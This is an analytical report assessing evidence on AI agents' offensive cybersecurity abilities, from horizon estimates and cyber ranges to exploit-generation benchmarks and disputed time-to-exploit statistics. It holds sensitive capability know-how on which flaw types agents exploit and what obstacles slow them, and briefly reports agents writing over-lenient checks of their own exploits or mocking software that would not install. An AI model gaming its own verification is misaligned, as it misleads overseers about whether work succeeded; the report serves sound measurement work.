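*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) estimated that the best models could succeed half the time at tasks that take people 6 minutes, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. The human times behind the estimate were weak. Peters later acknowledged that they relied heavily on AI assistance rather than timed professionals. All the longer tasks also came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text.

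AISI has better human data, though still not much of it. It has measured expert times for just over a third of its tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. The newer figure means the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than less than threefold. Leaving out any single model keeps the figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result.

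Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because the test had become too easy for them. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When a model hardly ever fails, the data don't show how long tasks must be before its success rate drops to 80%, so that length could be almost anything above 12 hours.

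AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the resulting horizons understate what someone with a larger token budget could do.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, directly measured the effect of the token budget. Its study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget raised the horizon by about as much as ten months of progress in the models.

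Although the two organisations used different tasks and success rates, they agree fairly well on how fast the horizons are growing. The lengths of the horizons are less certain. If the experts who supplied the times were slower than a specialist in a particular kind of flaw, every horizon that relies on those times is too long for that kind of flaw. This problem affects the doubling time less, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out in comparisons between models.

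### A network with no planted way in

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. In the first two, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the attacker started with access to a small, undefended network. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results on a harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a research company, with stronger security and no route in that the designers had planted on purpose. The agents received a goal and no instructions about how to reach it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of successful runs, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

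| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Every other run by the two newer models succeeded, so the medians don't leave out any failures, which is rare in this field. GPT-6.2 Astra finished the same task to the same standard about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra.

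This is a speedup of one model over another, and there is no human time to compare it with. AISI spent five months building the range, as Thesis9 points out, so that figure is not a human time for completing it. Some news coverage still compared it with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

The work was closer to exploit development than most range exercises are. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges.

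But a real attack would probably take longer. A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so the times leave out a stage AISI had meant to include. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and Zorz notes that AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons. OpenAI's safeguards were off too, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated the runs.

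### Teams that chose to use AI

Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, has far more human data than RAND or AISI. Its three-day NeuroGrid contest had 36 challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Across all participants, the AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the teams without AI in the same period, and among elite teams, up to 4.1 times as many. The weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without AI, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

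The company also says the elite AI teams completed challenges 312% faster. This is probably the same result in another form, since 312% faster means 4.12 times as fast. The gap in the share of challenges solved was much smaller. The top AI teams solved 27% and the top human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. The AI teams worked faster on the easier challenges but apparently still couldn't solve most of the hard ones.

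Teams chose whether to use AI. Tang and colleagues describe NeuroGrid as a contest organised around AI agents, so teams that brought an agent may have been better prepared or more motivated than teams that didn't. Many of the 958 human-only teams could have been casual entrants who solved a few challenges and left. Random assignment would have spread such entrants across both groups.

Sorting the teams by their results creates another problem. If AI lifts an average team into the top 5%, the analysis compares that team with the best human-only teams, whose members are more skilled. Likewise, an AI team that scores badly despite the help might be less skilled than the human-only teams ranked beside it, which could account for some of the 12.5%. Hack The Box also sells training, and its chief executive presented the results as evidence that human expertise is still necessary. The numbers may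 be correct, but they don't measure how much an agent would have sped up a given team.

### Agents against professional testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) used a real university network with about 8,000 machines as the target. They asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. They ran their own agent system, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only what it found in the first ten. They gave more credit for flaws that were serious or hard to exploit.

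| Contestant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Place | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 6.9 on average | 97% | 1st to 13th | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 2nd | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 7th | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 11th | Not reported |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Lin and colleagues emphasise that some versions cost $18 an hour, but the $18 version came seventh, and nearly half its reports were wrong.

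In the same ten hours, the better version of ARTEMIS found about 1.3 times as many valid flaws as the average professional, and the cheaper version found slightly fewer. Both results are far below the speedups AI companies advertise, even though ARTEMIS could run up to eight sub-agents at once.

Time per finding can be misleading when the findings aren't comparable. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes with four valid findings, an average of less than five minutes each. If the professionals used exactly ten hours, they averaged 87 minutes per finding. By that measure, Codex was more than 17 times as fast, but it scored lower than eight of the ten professionals because it mostly reported simple problems that an automatic scanner could find.

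The experiment was only partly realistic. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up on early discoveries than they had here. The professional who ranked first had studied the network before the official start. Lin and colleagues say the sample was too small for a meaningful statistical test. The models they used date from 2025, so current agents would probably rank higher.

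Some of the differences between people and agents had little to do with security knowledge. ARTEMIS had trouble with software that required clicking on a screen, and it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found that way. It also exploited an old server that none of the professionals did. Their browsers refused to load the server's page and they gave up, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

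### Do agents make experts faster?

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) timed AI agents against skilled people on reverse engineering, which is part of an exploit developer's job. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, as Mythos Preview had to do with the Windows patches. The researchers gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had already analysed in an earlier study. For each program, the human baseline was the ten people who scored the most points for understanding per minute.

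GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as these people did. The models took 10.5 minutes on average for one program, compared with 75 minutes for the people, and 11.1 minutes for the other, compared with 46.6, making them 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast.

These figures are more convincing than most because the people and the agents had the same task and scoring, and the people were the quickest of the 48. The figures exclude the six models that did worse, but someone choosing a tool would exclude them too. The main limit is that the test covers little of the job. Both programs were small, and neither the people nor the agents could run them. If reading code takes half of an exploit project, reading it 7.2 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

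Doria and colleagues compared agents with people, but the earlier study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026), also looked at people working with a language model. Basque recorded 24 novices and 24 experts at work. Help from a model raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts, but the experts gained almost nothing from it.

That agrees with the RAND trial, in which novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, but in the Hack The Box contest the elite teams gained most. Both patterns could be real, because a chatbot mostly explains things, many of which experts already know, whereas an agent can take over hours of work that an expert knows how to direct and check. The contest result could also come from how Hack The Box sorted the teams. Only a trial that randomly assigns experts to work with or without agents could settle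 the question.

No published trial appears to have timed expert exploit developers with and without current agents. AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy could help a human attacker. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) defines help as what agents accomplish on their own, so it does not measure help to humans either.

Such a trial would be expensive. At the median of 22 days per exploit in RAND's older data, 20 experts writing one exploit each without AI would need about 440 days in total, not counting the time to test an agent. Researchers could save most of that time by choosing flaws that an expert can exploit in a day, but the result might not apply to exploits that take weeks.

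## Do the results hold across programming languages and frameworks?

Most of the measured times for writing exploits so far come from software written in C and C++, such as browser engines and operating-system kernels. Tests on web applications and the packages they depend on, which mostly use other languages, are smaller and usually involve older models. Success rates in those tests range from none of 12 flaws to all 12. The programming language seems to explain only part of this range. Results also depend on how old the model is, how hard the software is to install, whether an attacker has to log in, and how testers check the result.

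### Getting the software to run

The broadest test, reported in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), covers 29 languages. It evaluates CVE-GENIE, a system that tries to reproduce a flaw starting from its entry in the public catalogue. The system downloads the vulnerable version of the software, the fix and any public advisory. Its agents then install the software, write an exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. After each of these jobs, a critic agent looks for shortcuts, such as building a mock version of a program that wouldn't install.

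CVE-GENIE made up to three attempts to reproduce each of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 (51%), including at least one in 22 of the 29 languages represented. These results are dated because the system ran on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which came out in early 2025.

CVE-GENIE's success rate varied widely by type of software. It reproduced 163 of 224 flaws in libraries and frameworks (73%), 171 of 383 in web applications (45%), and 6 of 34 in desktop applications (18%). A library often installs with a single command, while a web application may need a database, configuration files and user accounts before anyone can attack it.

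The successes include five flaws in Symfony, a PHP framework, and four in Rails, a Ruby framework. Reproducing a flaw in a framework is easier than attacking a particular site built on it, because the site may never use the faulty part or may keep it behind a login.

CVE-GENIE failed on 413 flaws. Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, attributes 110 of these failures to set-up, 198 to limits on time and money, and 52 to other technical errors. According to Ullah and colleagues, about 80% of the 198 ran out of money, and in about 41% of those cases the agents were still trying to build the software. Adding these cases to the 110, set-up stopped the agents on roughly 175 flaws, or more than 40% of the failures. The agents couldn't set up Discourse, a forum program, for any of its flaws, because its installation instructions are on an outside website that they couldn't open.

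Shaikh's own system, FORGE, writes a small web application that uses the vulnerable package and attacks that instead of working with the original project. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got applications running for 424 of 603 flaws from CVE-GENIE's list and triggered the flaw in 409 of them. In 328 cases the attack went further, for example by extracting data.

The 409 successes are 68% of the 603 flaws, but this isn't comparable with CVE-GENIE's 51%, because FORGE's applications have no logins or other production defences and are deliberately designed so that an attack can succeed. Still, FORGE triggered 182 of the 287 flaws on which CVE-GENIE had failed. FORGE's newer model, Sonnet 4.5, may explain some of these, but many of CVE-GENIE's failures probably had little to do with how hard the flaws were to exploit.

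Set-up can also take longer than writing the exploit. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed each stage for three agents. Successful runs by one of them, OpenHands, averaged 34 minutes, of which set-up took 18.2, finding the flaw in the code took 4.3 and writing the proof of concept took 11.5. Even if writing the proof of concept had taken no time, these runs would have been only about 1.5 times faster.

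An attacker can sometimes skip the set-up, because the target is already running on someone else's server. But practising on a live site risks detection, so a careful attacker would probably still want a private copy.

### Web applications and logins

Liu and colleagues first tried 20 agents on three web flaws, then ran the best three on 80 flaws in software written in Python, PHP, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. The agents had an hour to install the application, find the flaw from its description and trigger it. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws with three attempts at each and on 10% with one. All the models date from 2025.

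The published percentages imply these counts for the best combination:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | Outside data changes a template that JavaScript objects share | 5 of 8 |
| Cross-site request forgery | A hostile page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request | 3 of 5 |
| Path traversal | Outside data determines which file the program opens | 4 of 11 |
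| Cross-site scripting | The site passes an attacker's script to other visitors | 3 of 19 |
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches an address that the attacker chose | 2 of 13 |
| Remote code execution | The server runs the attacker's code | 1 of 12 |
| SQL injection | The database runs a visitor's text as a command | 0 of 12 |

The agents did best on prototype pollution, which occurs in packages that are easy to install. They did badly where the application needed several services, such as a database and separate front and back ends. Their score of zero on SQL injection is unlikely to mean that the models didn't understand the flaw, since it is one of the best documented in computing.

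A further experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws suggests that logging in is a major obstacle. OpenHands with Sonnet 4 triggered 67% of the flaws when Liu and colleagues supplied a valid login token, 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it had no information about logging in. Averaged over all nine combinations of agent and model, the rates were 50%, 28% and 3%. The researchers had barred the agents from using a web browser, which made logging in harder than it would be for a person or for many current agents.

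An application that is already running can still be hard to exploit. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, and gave them a working copy of each application. Their system, AXE, also received the source code, the suspected type of flaw and its location. It exploited 12 of the 40 flaws (30%) within five runs. A single agent with the same information exploited 7, and a version of AXE without the code or the hints exploited 4.

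A static analyser reports a flaw's type and location, so it may work well with an agent. But Sajadi and colleagues worked out the locations by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits, and a static analyser's alerts would often be less precise.

In 15 of the 25 failures examined, the agents misunderstood what the flaw allowed. They attacked the wrong part of the application in 11 and neglected a precondition, such as a login or a setting, in another 11 (some runs had more than one problem). AXE ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the 30% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

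### Packages in JavaScript and Java

Success rates are higher for JavaScript packages, which an agent can install and call directly. Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel (2025) tested their system, *PoCGen*, on 560 known flaws in packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. It uses the static analyser CodeQL to trace how outside data could reach a dangerous operation. A language model then writes an exploit, and the system runs it and returns any errors to the model for another try.

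PoCGen with GPT-5 mini exploited an average of 395 flaws (71%) over three runs. Explode.js, an earlier tool without a language model, exploited 182. A general-purpose agent using the same model as PoCGen exploited 28 of a sample of 100.

Successful runs took about 7 minutes on average, and all runs about 11. Counting failures, each success took about 16 minutes of machine time and cost about 3.5 cents in model calls. No other exploit in this field has cost so little, but the task is unusually small. The average package has 8,300 lines of code, and the exploit only has to misuse one of its functions from a script on the same machine.

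*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnSage, which has to find a flaw before exploiting it. VulnSage exploited 254 of 475 flaws (53%) from the same collection that PoCGen used. Chen and colleagues describe this as 34.64% more than Explode.js, which exploited 166, but they divided the difference of 88 by VulnSage's total. Dividing by Explode.js's total gives a gain of 53%.

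When run on about 60,000 JavaScript packages and 81,000 Java packages, VulnSage exploited 149 flaws in the JavaScript packages and 34 in the Java packages. Of these 183 flaws, 146 were previously unknown, and 73 of those had CVE numbers by January 2026.

This is one of the few tests that time the same system in two languages. An alert took an average of 5.8 minutes and cost $0.64 in JavaScript, compared with 8 minutes and $1.04 in Java. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher cost to Java's longer code. But successful runs took only 14% longer in Java than in JavaScript, and failed runs were shorter in Java, so most of the difference in time must come from a larger share of failures in the Java sample.

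### Checking that an exploit worked

A crash can automatically confirm a memory flaw, but a permission flaw, such as a website that shows customers each other's invoices, needs its own check. CVE-GENIE writes a separate check for each flaw. For one server that deleted records without verifying who had made the request, the check creates a record, runs the exploit without logging in, and tests whether the record is gone.

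Such checks can be wrong. When Ullah and colleagues removed the critics and accepted any exploit that passed its own check, only 8 of 15 reproductions were genuine. An agent that writes both the exploit and its test can easily make the test too lenient.

With the critics in place, CVE-GENIE reproduced 19 of 36 flaws in the general improper access control category, about the same rate as for flaws overall. It reproduced only 2 of the 9 invoice-type flaws, in which changing an identifier reveals someone else's data. The result for the general category suggests that permission flaws may not be much harder to exploit than other flaws once somebody has described the broken rule. An agent searching for unknown flaws has no such description, so it could do much worse.

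PoCGen and VulnSage each cover only five types of flaw, and every type has a ready-made check. For command injection, the check is whether a harmless test command ran. None of the types concerns permissions, so the 71% is weak evidence about JavaScript flaws in general. A fixed check can also reject a real flaw. In one package, no exploit could have passed PoCGen's check, although a simple exploit for the flaw exists.

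FORGE relies mainly on a language model to judge success. In an audit of 91 of the model's verdicts, 92% had adequate evidence. That is a good rate, but this method is weaker than automatically testing the result.

### Does the language itself matter?

Models learn from public code, which contains far more of some languages than others. In the 80-flaw web test, the success rate was highest for PHP (38.9%) and lowest for TypeScript (11.1%). Liu and colleagues suggest that models did well on PHP because so much security research covers it, which puts many examples in the training data.

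That explanation is plausible but untested. The six languages average only about 13 of the 80 flaws each, and the types of flaw differ between languages. TypeScript is also very popular, so popularity alone can't explain why it came last.

FORGE's results suggest that building the software may matter as much. FORGE failed to get a test application running for 74% of Rust flaws, 45% of TypeScript flaws and 39% of Ruby flaws, but for only 17% in Java, 6% in PHP and 5% in C#. PHP and TypeScript again differ widely, this time in a step that comes before the attack.

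A single project can also distort the results for a language. CVE-GENIE reproduced 35 flaws in one TypeScript application, Lunary, or 8% of all the flaws it reproduced. Once an agent can install a project, the project's other flaws become easier to test. Of the 841 flaws, 536 share a package with at least one other, so they can't be treated as independent trials.

The available tools also differ between languages. Without CodeQL's data-flow paths, PoCGen's success rate fell from 71% to 21%. A similar system for a language without a good static analyser might succeed much less often, even if the model knew the language well.

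To isolate the effect of language, someone could write the same small application, with the same flaw, in several languages and run the same agent on each. The same method would work for frameworks.

### Published flaws and memorised answers

If a model's training data includes the advisory or a public exploit for a flaw, the model may repeat the answer without working it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 80 flaws were public before the models' training ended, so even 22.5% may be too high. In contrast, the AXE and CVE-GENIE tests used flaws published after their models' training data ended.

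This protection against memorisation is lost when newer models are tested on the same flaws. Sonnet 4.5 came out after all of CVE-GENIE's flaws were public, so FORGE, which used it, may have benefited from memorisation where CVE-GENIE could not. Rerunning an old test with a current model mixes the effects of better reasoning and better recall, so a useful rerun needs new flaws as well as a new model.

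To check for memorisation, Simsek and colleagues tested PoCGen on 126 npm flaws reported from January 2025 onwards, after GPT-5 mini's training data ended. PoCGen exploited 76 of them (60%), compared with 71% of the older flaws. The gap is only slightly larger than chance would explain, and the newer flaws may be harder. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of PoCGen's success on older flaws. But the researchers left out flaws that needed a particular server or another complex environment, so the test covers the easier part of real work.

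VulnSage's 146 unknown flaws are also good evidence against memorisation, because nobody had published an exploit for them.

The most recent test outside C and C++ concerns smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In SCONE-bench, a benchmark that Anthropic helped to develop, a model must find a flaw in a contract and take its funds in a local simulation. For the 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose exploits were reported after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with up to eight attempts at each, and was the only model tested to do so.

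With only 12 contracts, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The test also included only contracts that had already been attacked in the real world, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly flag a safe contract.

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the simulated revenue, which came to $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model's. One or two contracts with large balances can dominate such a total, so the number of contracts is easier to interpret. The simulation avoids most of the obstacles in web applications, because it needs no login and the stolen balance can be used to check success automatically. CVE-GENIE, which used older models and had to install whole projects, reproduced only 1 of 13 flaws in blockchain and financial software.

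### The evidence for each setting

The table lists one main test for each setting. The AI Cyber Challenge included Java as well as C, and IRIS searched Java projects, but both tested whether AI could find flaws, not whether it could exploit them.

| Setting | Main test | Flaws | Success rate | Agent time reported? | People timed? | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ programs | ExploitGym | 520 | 21%, or 5% with mitigations on | Yes | No | Academic researchers and Anthropic |
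| Browser engines | ExploitBench | 41 | 44% | No, only turns | No | Academic researchers and Anthropic |
| Operating-system kernels | ExploitGym | 193 | 11%, or 4% with mitigations on | Yes | No | Academic researchers and Anthropic |
| Closed-source binaries | Anthropic's Windows test | 21 | 38% | Yes, up to 18 hours | No | Anthropic |
| Java | VulnSage, by Chen and colleagues | 363 alerts, many of them false | 9% of alerts | Yes, 8 minutes per alert | No | Its developers, mostly at Alibaba |
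| JavaScript packages | PoCGen, by Simsek and colleagues | 560 older, 126 recent | 71% and 60% | Yes, 11 minutes per run | No | Its developers |
| PHP and Python web applications | Liu and colleagues | 80 in six languages | 22.5% overall, 39% for PHP | Yes, 26 to 34 minutes per success | No | Researchers who had not built the agents |
| Smart contracts | SCONE-bench, by Cheng and colleagues | 12 | 100% in up to eight attempts | No | No | Anthropic |
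| Rust and Go | FORGE, by Shaikh, for Rust; Liu and colleagues for Go | Part of 603; part of 80 | Rust at most 26%; Go between 11% and 39% | Not by language | No | FORGE's developer; outside researchers |

The success rates can't be used to rank the settings because the results in the first four rows and for smart contracts come from models released in 2026, while the rest come from models released in 2025. Current models would very likely do better in those older tests, but it's impossible to tell from these figures by how much.

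None of these tests timed people on the same flaws, so there is no measured speedup for any of the table's nine rows. For closed-source binaries, agents and people have analysed the same two small programs, but that test didn't include writing an exploit. Chen and colleagues estimate that an expert would need more than an hour to dismiss one difficult false alarm, but they didn't time anyone.

In an earlier study that Ullah and colleagues cite, 43 people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux software, or about 10 hours per flaw. CVE-GENIE's successful runs in preliminary tests took about 18 minutes. If the earlier study is used as a human baseline, this would suggest that CVE-GENIE is about 33 times faster.

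But failed runs averaged up to 35 minutes, and the system tried each unsolved flaw three times. Including those failures brings the agent time to roughly two hours per success and the ratio to about 5. That ratio still isn't a valid measure of speedup, because the people worked on memory flaws, while CVE-GENIE worked mostly on flaws in web applications and libraries.

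## Has the time from disclosure to attack fallen, and is AI the cause?

Security companies use records of real attacks to estimate time to exploit, the gap between a flaw's disclosure and an attack that uses it. Several of their estimates have fallen from months to days or hours. Attacks probably follow disclosure sooner than they did in 2018, but some of the recorded fall comes from the way companies calculate the figures. Most of it also happened before AI agents could write serious exploits, although news reports often credit AI. The evidence that AI is speeding up attacks is stronger for 2026, but it consists mainly of monthly counts and a few individual cases.

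### Where the best-known figures come from

Five figures circulate widely. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of minus seven days for 2025, from the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. This means that attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports a fall from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Time Drops from 125 Days to 12 Hours* (Montalbano) describes research by the company Cogent that found a fall from 125.3 days in January 2025 to half a day in April 2026. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) gives Microsoft's median as under 24 hours. The fifth figure, a fall from 56 days to under 10 hours, is usually credited to the security-testing company Synack.

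| Company | Start | End | Flaws in the sample | Type of average | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First exploitation | 138 for the 2023 figure | Mean | Incident response, threat intelligence |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Not given | Mean | Vulnerability data |
| Cogent | Not reported | A way to exploit the flaw | 69,159 CVEs | Not reported | AI tools for managing vulnerabilities |
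| Microsoft | Discovery | Weaponisation or active exploitation | Not reported | Median | Security software |
| Synack | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Not reported | Not reported | Penetration testing, partly by AI |

All five companies sell products that look more necessary when attacks get faster. That is a reason to check how each company arrived at its figures, though the figures may still be right.

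Montalbano describes Cogent's figure as the time attackers need to develop an exploit. Nobody can observe when attackers start work on tens of thousands of flaws, so the figure almost certainly measures the gap between two public dates. Most of the 69,159 CVEs have probably never had an exploit, so the average probably covers far fewer flaws. Blake gives two different end events for Microsoft's figure, and weeks can pass between someone building an exploit and someone using it.

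Synack's figure is hard to trace. Neither number appears in Synack (2026), the company's announcement of its report, and Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) says only "hours". The report analyses more than 11,000 flaws found by testing customers' systems, and such tests can't show when criminals first attacked. FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* attributes a median of 10 hours to Mandiant, which is also wrong. The article describes this figure as the time from public disclosure to the first working exploit. The Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks time to exploit, describes its own measure in almost the same words, so the figure may have come from there.

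Other pages make similar mistakes. Claw Times attributes Flashpoint's 44-day figure to Mandiant and treats it as the time it takes to develop an exploit. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* gives the year of Flashpoint's 745-day figure as 2018 instead of 2020.

Energy Central's *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025* reports that attackers exploited 28.3% of the 159 flaws on VulnCheck's list for that quarter, or about 45, within 24 hours of disclosure. VulnCheck sells data on exploits. FoxxeLabs and AlgeriaTech also misattribute this figure to Mandiant and present it as a share of all disclosed flaws. Around 12,000 CVEs came out in an average quarter that year, and 28.3% of those would have been about 3,400.

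### How a mean can fall below zero

Mandiant averages the number of days from the patch to the first attack, so a zero-day, which attackers exploit before the patch, adds a negative number. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, and every exploit takes ten days to write. For eight of the flaws, attackers start work the day the patch comes out and attack ten days later. The other two are zero-days that attackers had already been using for 30 days when the patches came out. The average is 2 days. If the next year is identical except that attackers had been using one of the zero-days for 120 days, the average falls to −7 days, even though exploits still take ten days to write.

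| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight N-days | +10 days each | +10 days each |
| Two zero-days | −30 and −30 days | −30 and −120 days |
| Mean | +2 days | −7 days |
| Median | +10 days | +10 days |
| Time to write each exploit | 10 days | 10 days |

The mean falls by nine days because one zero-day stayed secret for longer. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, would be +5 days in both years.

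Real data contain zero-days like this one. In a study of 52 flaws used in attacks by the security company Qualys, IT Brief New Zealand reports, attackers had exploited half of the flaws before disclosure, including a Windows kernel flaw 182 days before. That flaw alone makes the mean time from disclosure to attack 3.5 days lower than if it had first been exploited on the day of disclosure.

Exploiting flaws faster after their patches are published can't make the mean negative. Even if attackers exploited each of these flaws the moment its patch came out, each would contribute zero days. A mean of minus seven days therefore depends on how many zero-days there are and how long attackers use them before a patch is released.

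The share of zero-days in Mandiant's data rose from about 62% for 2021 and 2022, according to Duo, to 70% for 2023, when Mandiant counted 97 zero-days among 138 exploited flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives this rise and the faster exploitation of N-days as the two reasons the mean fell from 32 days to five.

AI could increase the number of zero-days by finding new flaws. But Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. So Mandiant, which published the most striking of the five figures, doesn't offer it as evidence that AI was causing breaches.

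### Why the latest years look fastest

A flaw disclosed in 2020 has had years to attract its first attack, but one disclosed in November 2025 had only a few weeks before the year ended. If its first attack comes 300 days after disclosure, the 2025 average can't include that time. Such missing times are censored, like those of an agent that reaches its time limit.

The bias can be very large. Suppose that ten flaws from every year eventually get exploited, always with the same delays. Four of the attacks come 10 days after disclosure, and the others come after 200, 500, 900, 1,300, 1,700 and 2,100 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, every flaw is disclosed on 1 January. Someone who calculates the averages on 31 December 2025 gets these results:

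| Year of disclosure | Flaws exploited so far | Average delay in the example | Flashpoint's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 674 days | 745 days |
| 2021 | 9 | 516 days | 518 days |
| 2022 | 8 | 368 days | 405 days |
| 2023 | 7 | 234 days | 296 days |
| 2024 | 6 | 123 days | 115 days |
| 2025 | 5 | 48 days | 44 days |

The attackers in this example never get faster, but the average falls by 93%, almost as much as Flashpoint's. The delays were chosen to produce a similar curve, so the match isn't evidence about real attackers. The comparison also assumes that Flashpoint grouped flaws by year of disclosure, which its report doesn't specify. The fall Flashpoint reported may still be partly real, but its yearly averages can't show how much.

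Cogent's series covers a shorter period but may have the same problem. A flaw disclosed on 1 April 2026 could not have shown a delay of 125 days before 4 August, however slow the attackers were.

The Zero Day Clock is an even clearer case. When Jericho (2026) criticised the site in *Zero Day Clock* in March 2026, the site's average was 2.3 years for 2018 and 1.6 days for 2026. Flaws disclosed in 2026 were then at most about ten weeks old, so the 2026 average could not include longer delays. StackHawk reports that the site's trimmed mean has since turned negative, but acknowledges that 2026 is a partial year.

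Analysts could avoid the bias by giving every flaw the same amount of time. For example, they could report the share of flaws exploited within 30 days of the patch, leaving out any flaw whose patch is less than 30 days old. StackHawk cites a Google analysis that comes close to this, in which attackers exploited 12% of the N-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages match 5, 12 and 23 of the 41 N-days in Mandiant's 2023 sample, so they almost certainly describe 2023. The same calculation for 2026 would be more informative than any of the five headline figures.

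Another way is to group flaws by the year in which evidence of an attack first appeared, however old the flaw was, so that slow exploits are not left out. VulnCheck did this for 884 flaws in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that the timing was highly consistent with 2024. This is good evidence against a sudden fall in the time to attack in 2025, especially since VulnCheck sells exploit data and has little to gain from reporting no change.

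Rapid7, another security company, did find a fall that year, but it measured the time from a flaw's publication to a different end event, the flaw's addition to the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. Both could fall just because CISA added flaws to its list sooner. The 2025 mean is nearly six times the median, so accurate reports of the same data could give the time as either five days or four weeks.

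### Most of the fall came before capable agents

Mandiant's figures go back further than most:

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days |

The last two figures come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean fell by 70 days over the whole period, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. In 2024, researchers still considered it a new finding that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 13 disclosed flaws, many of them in websites.

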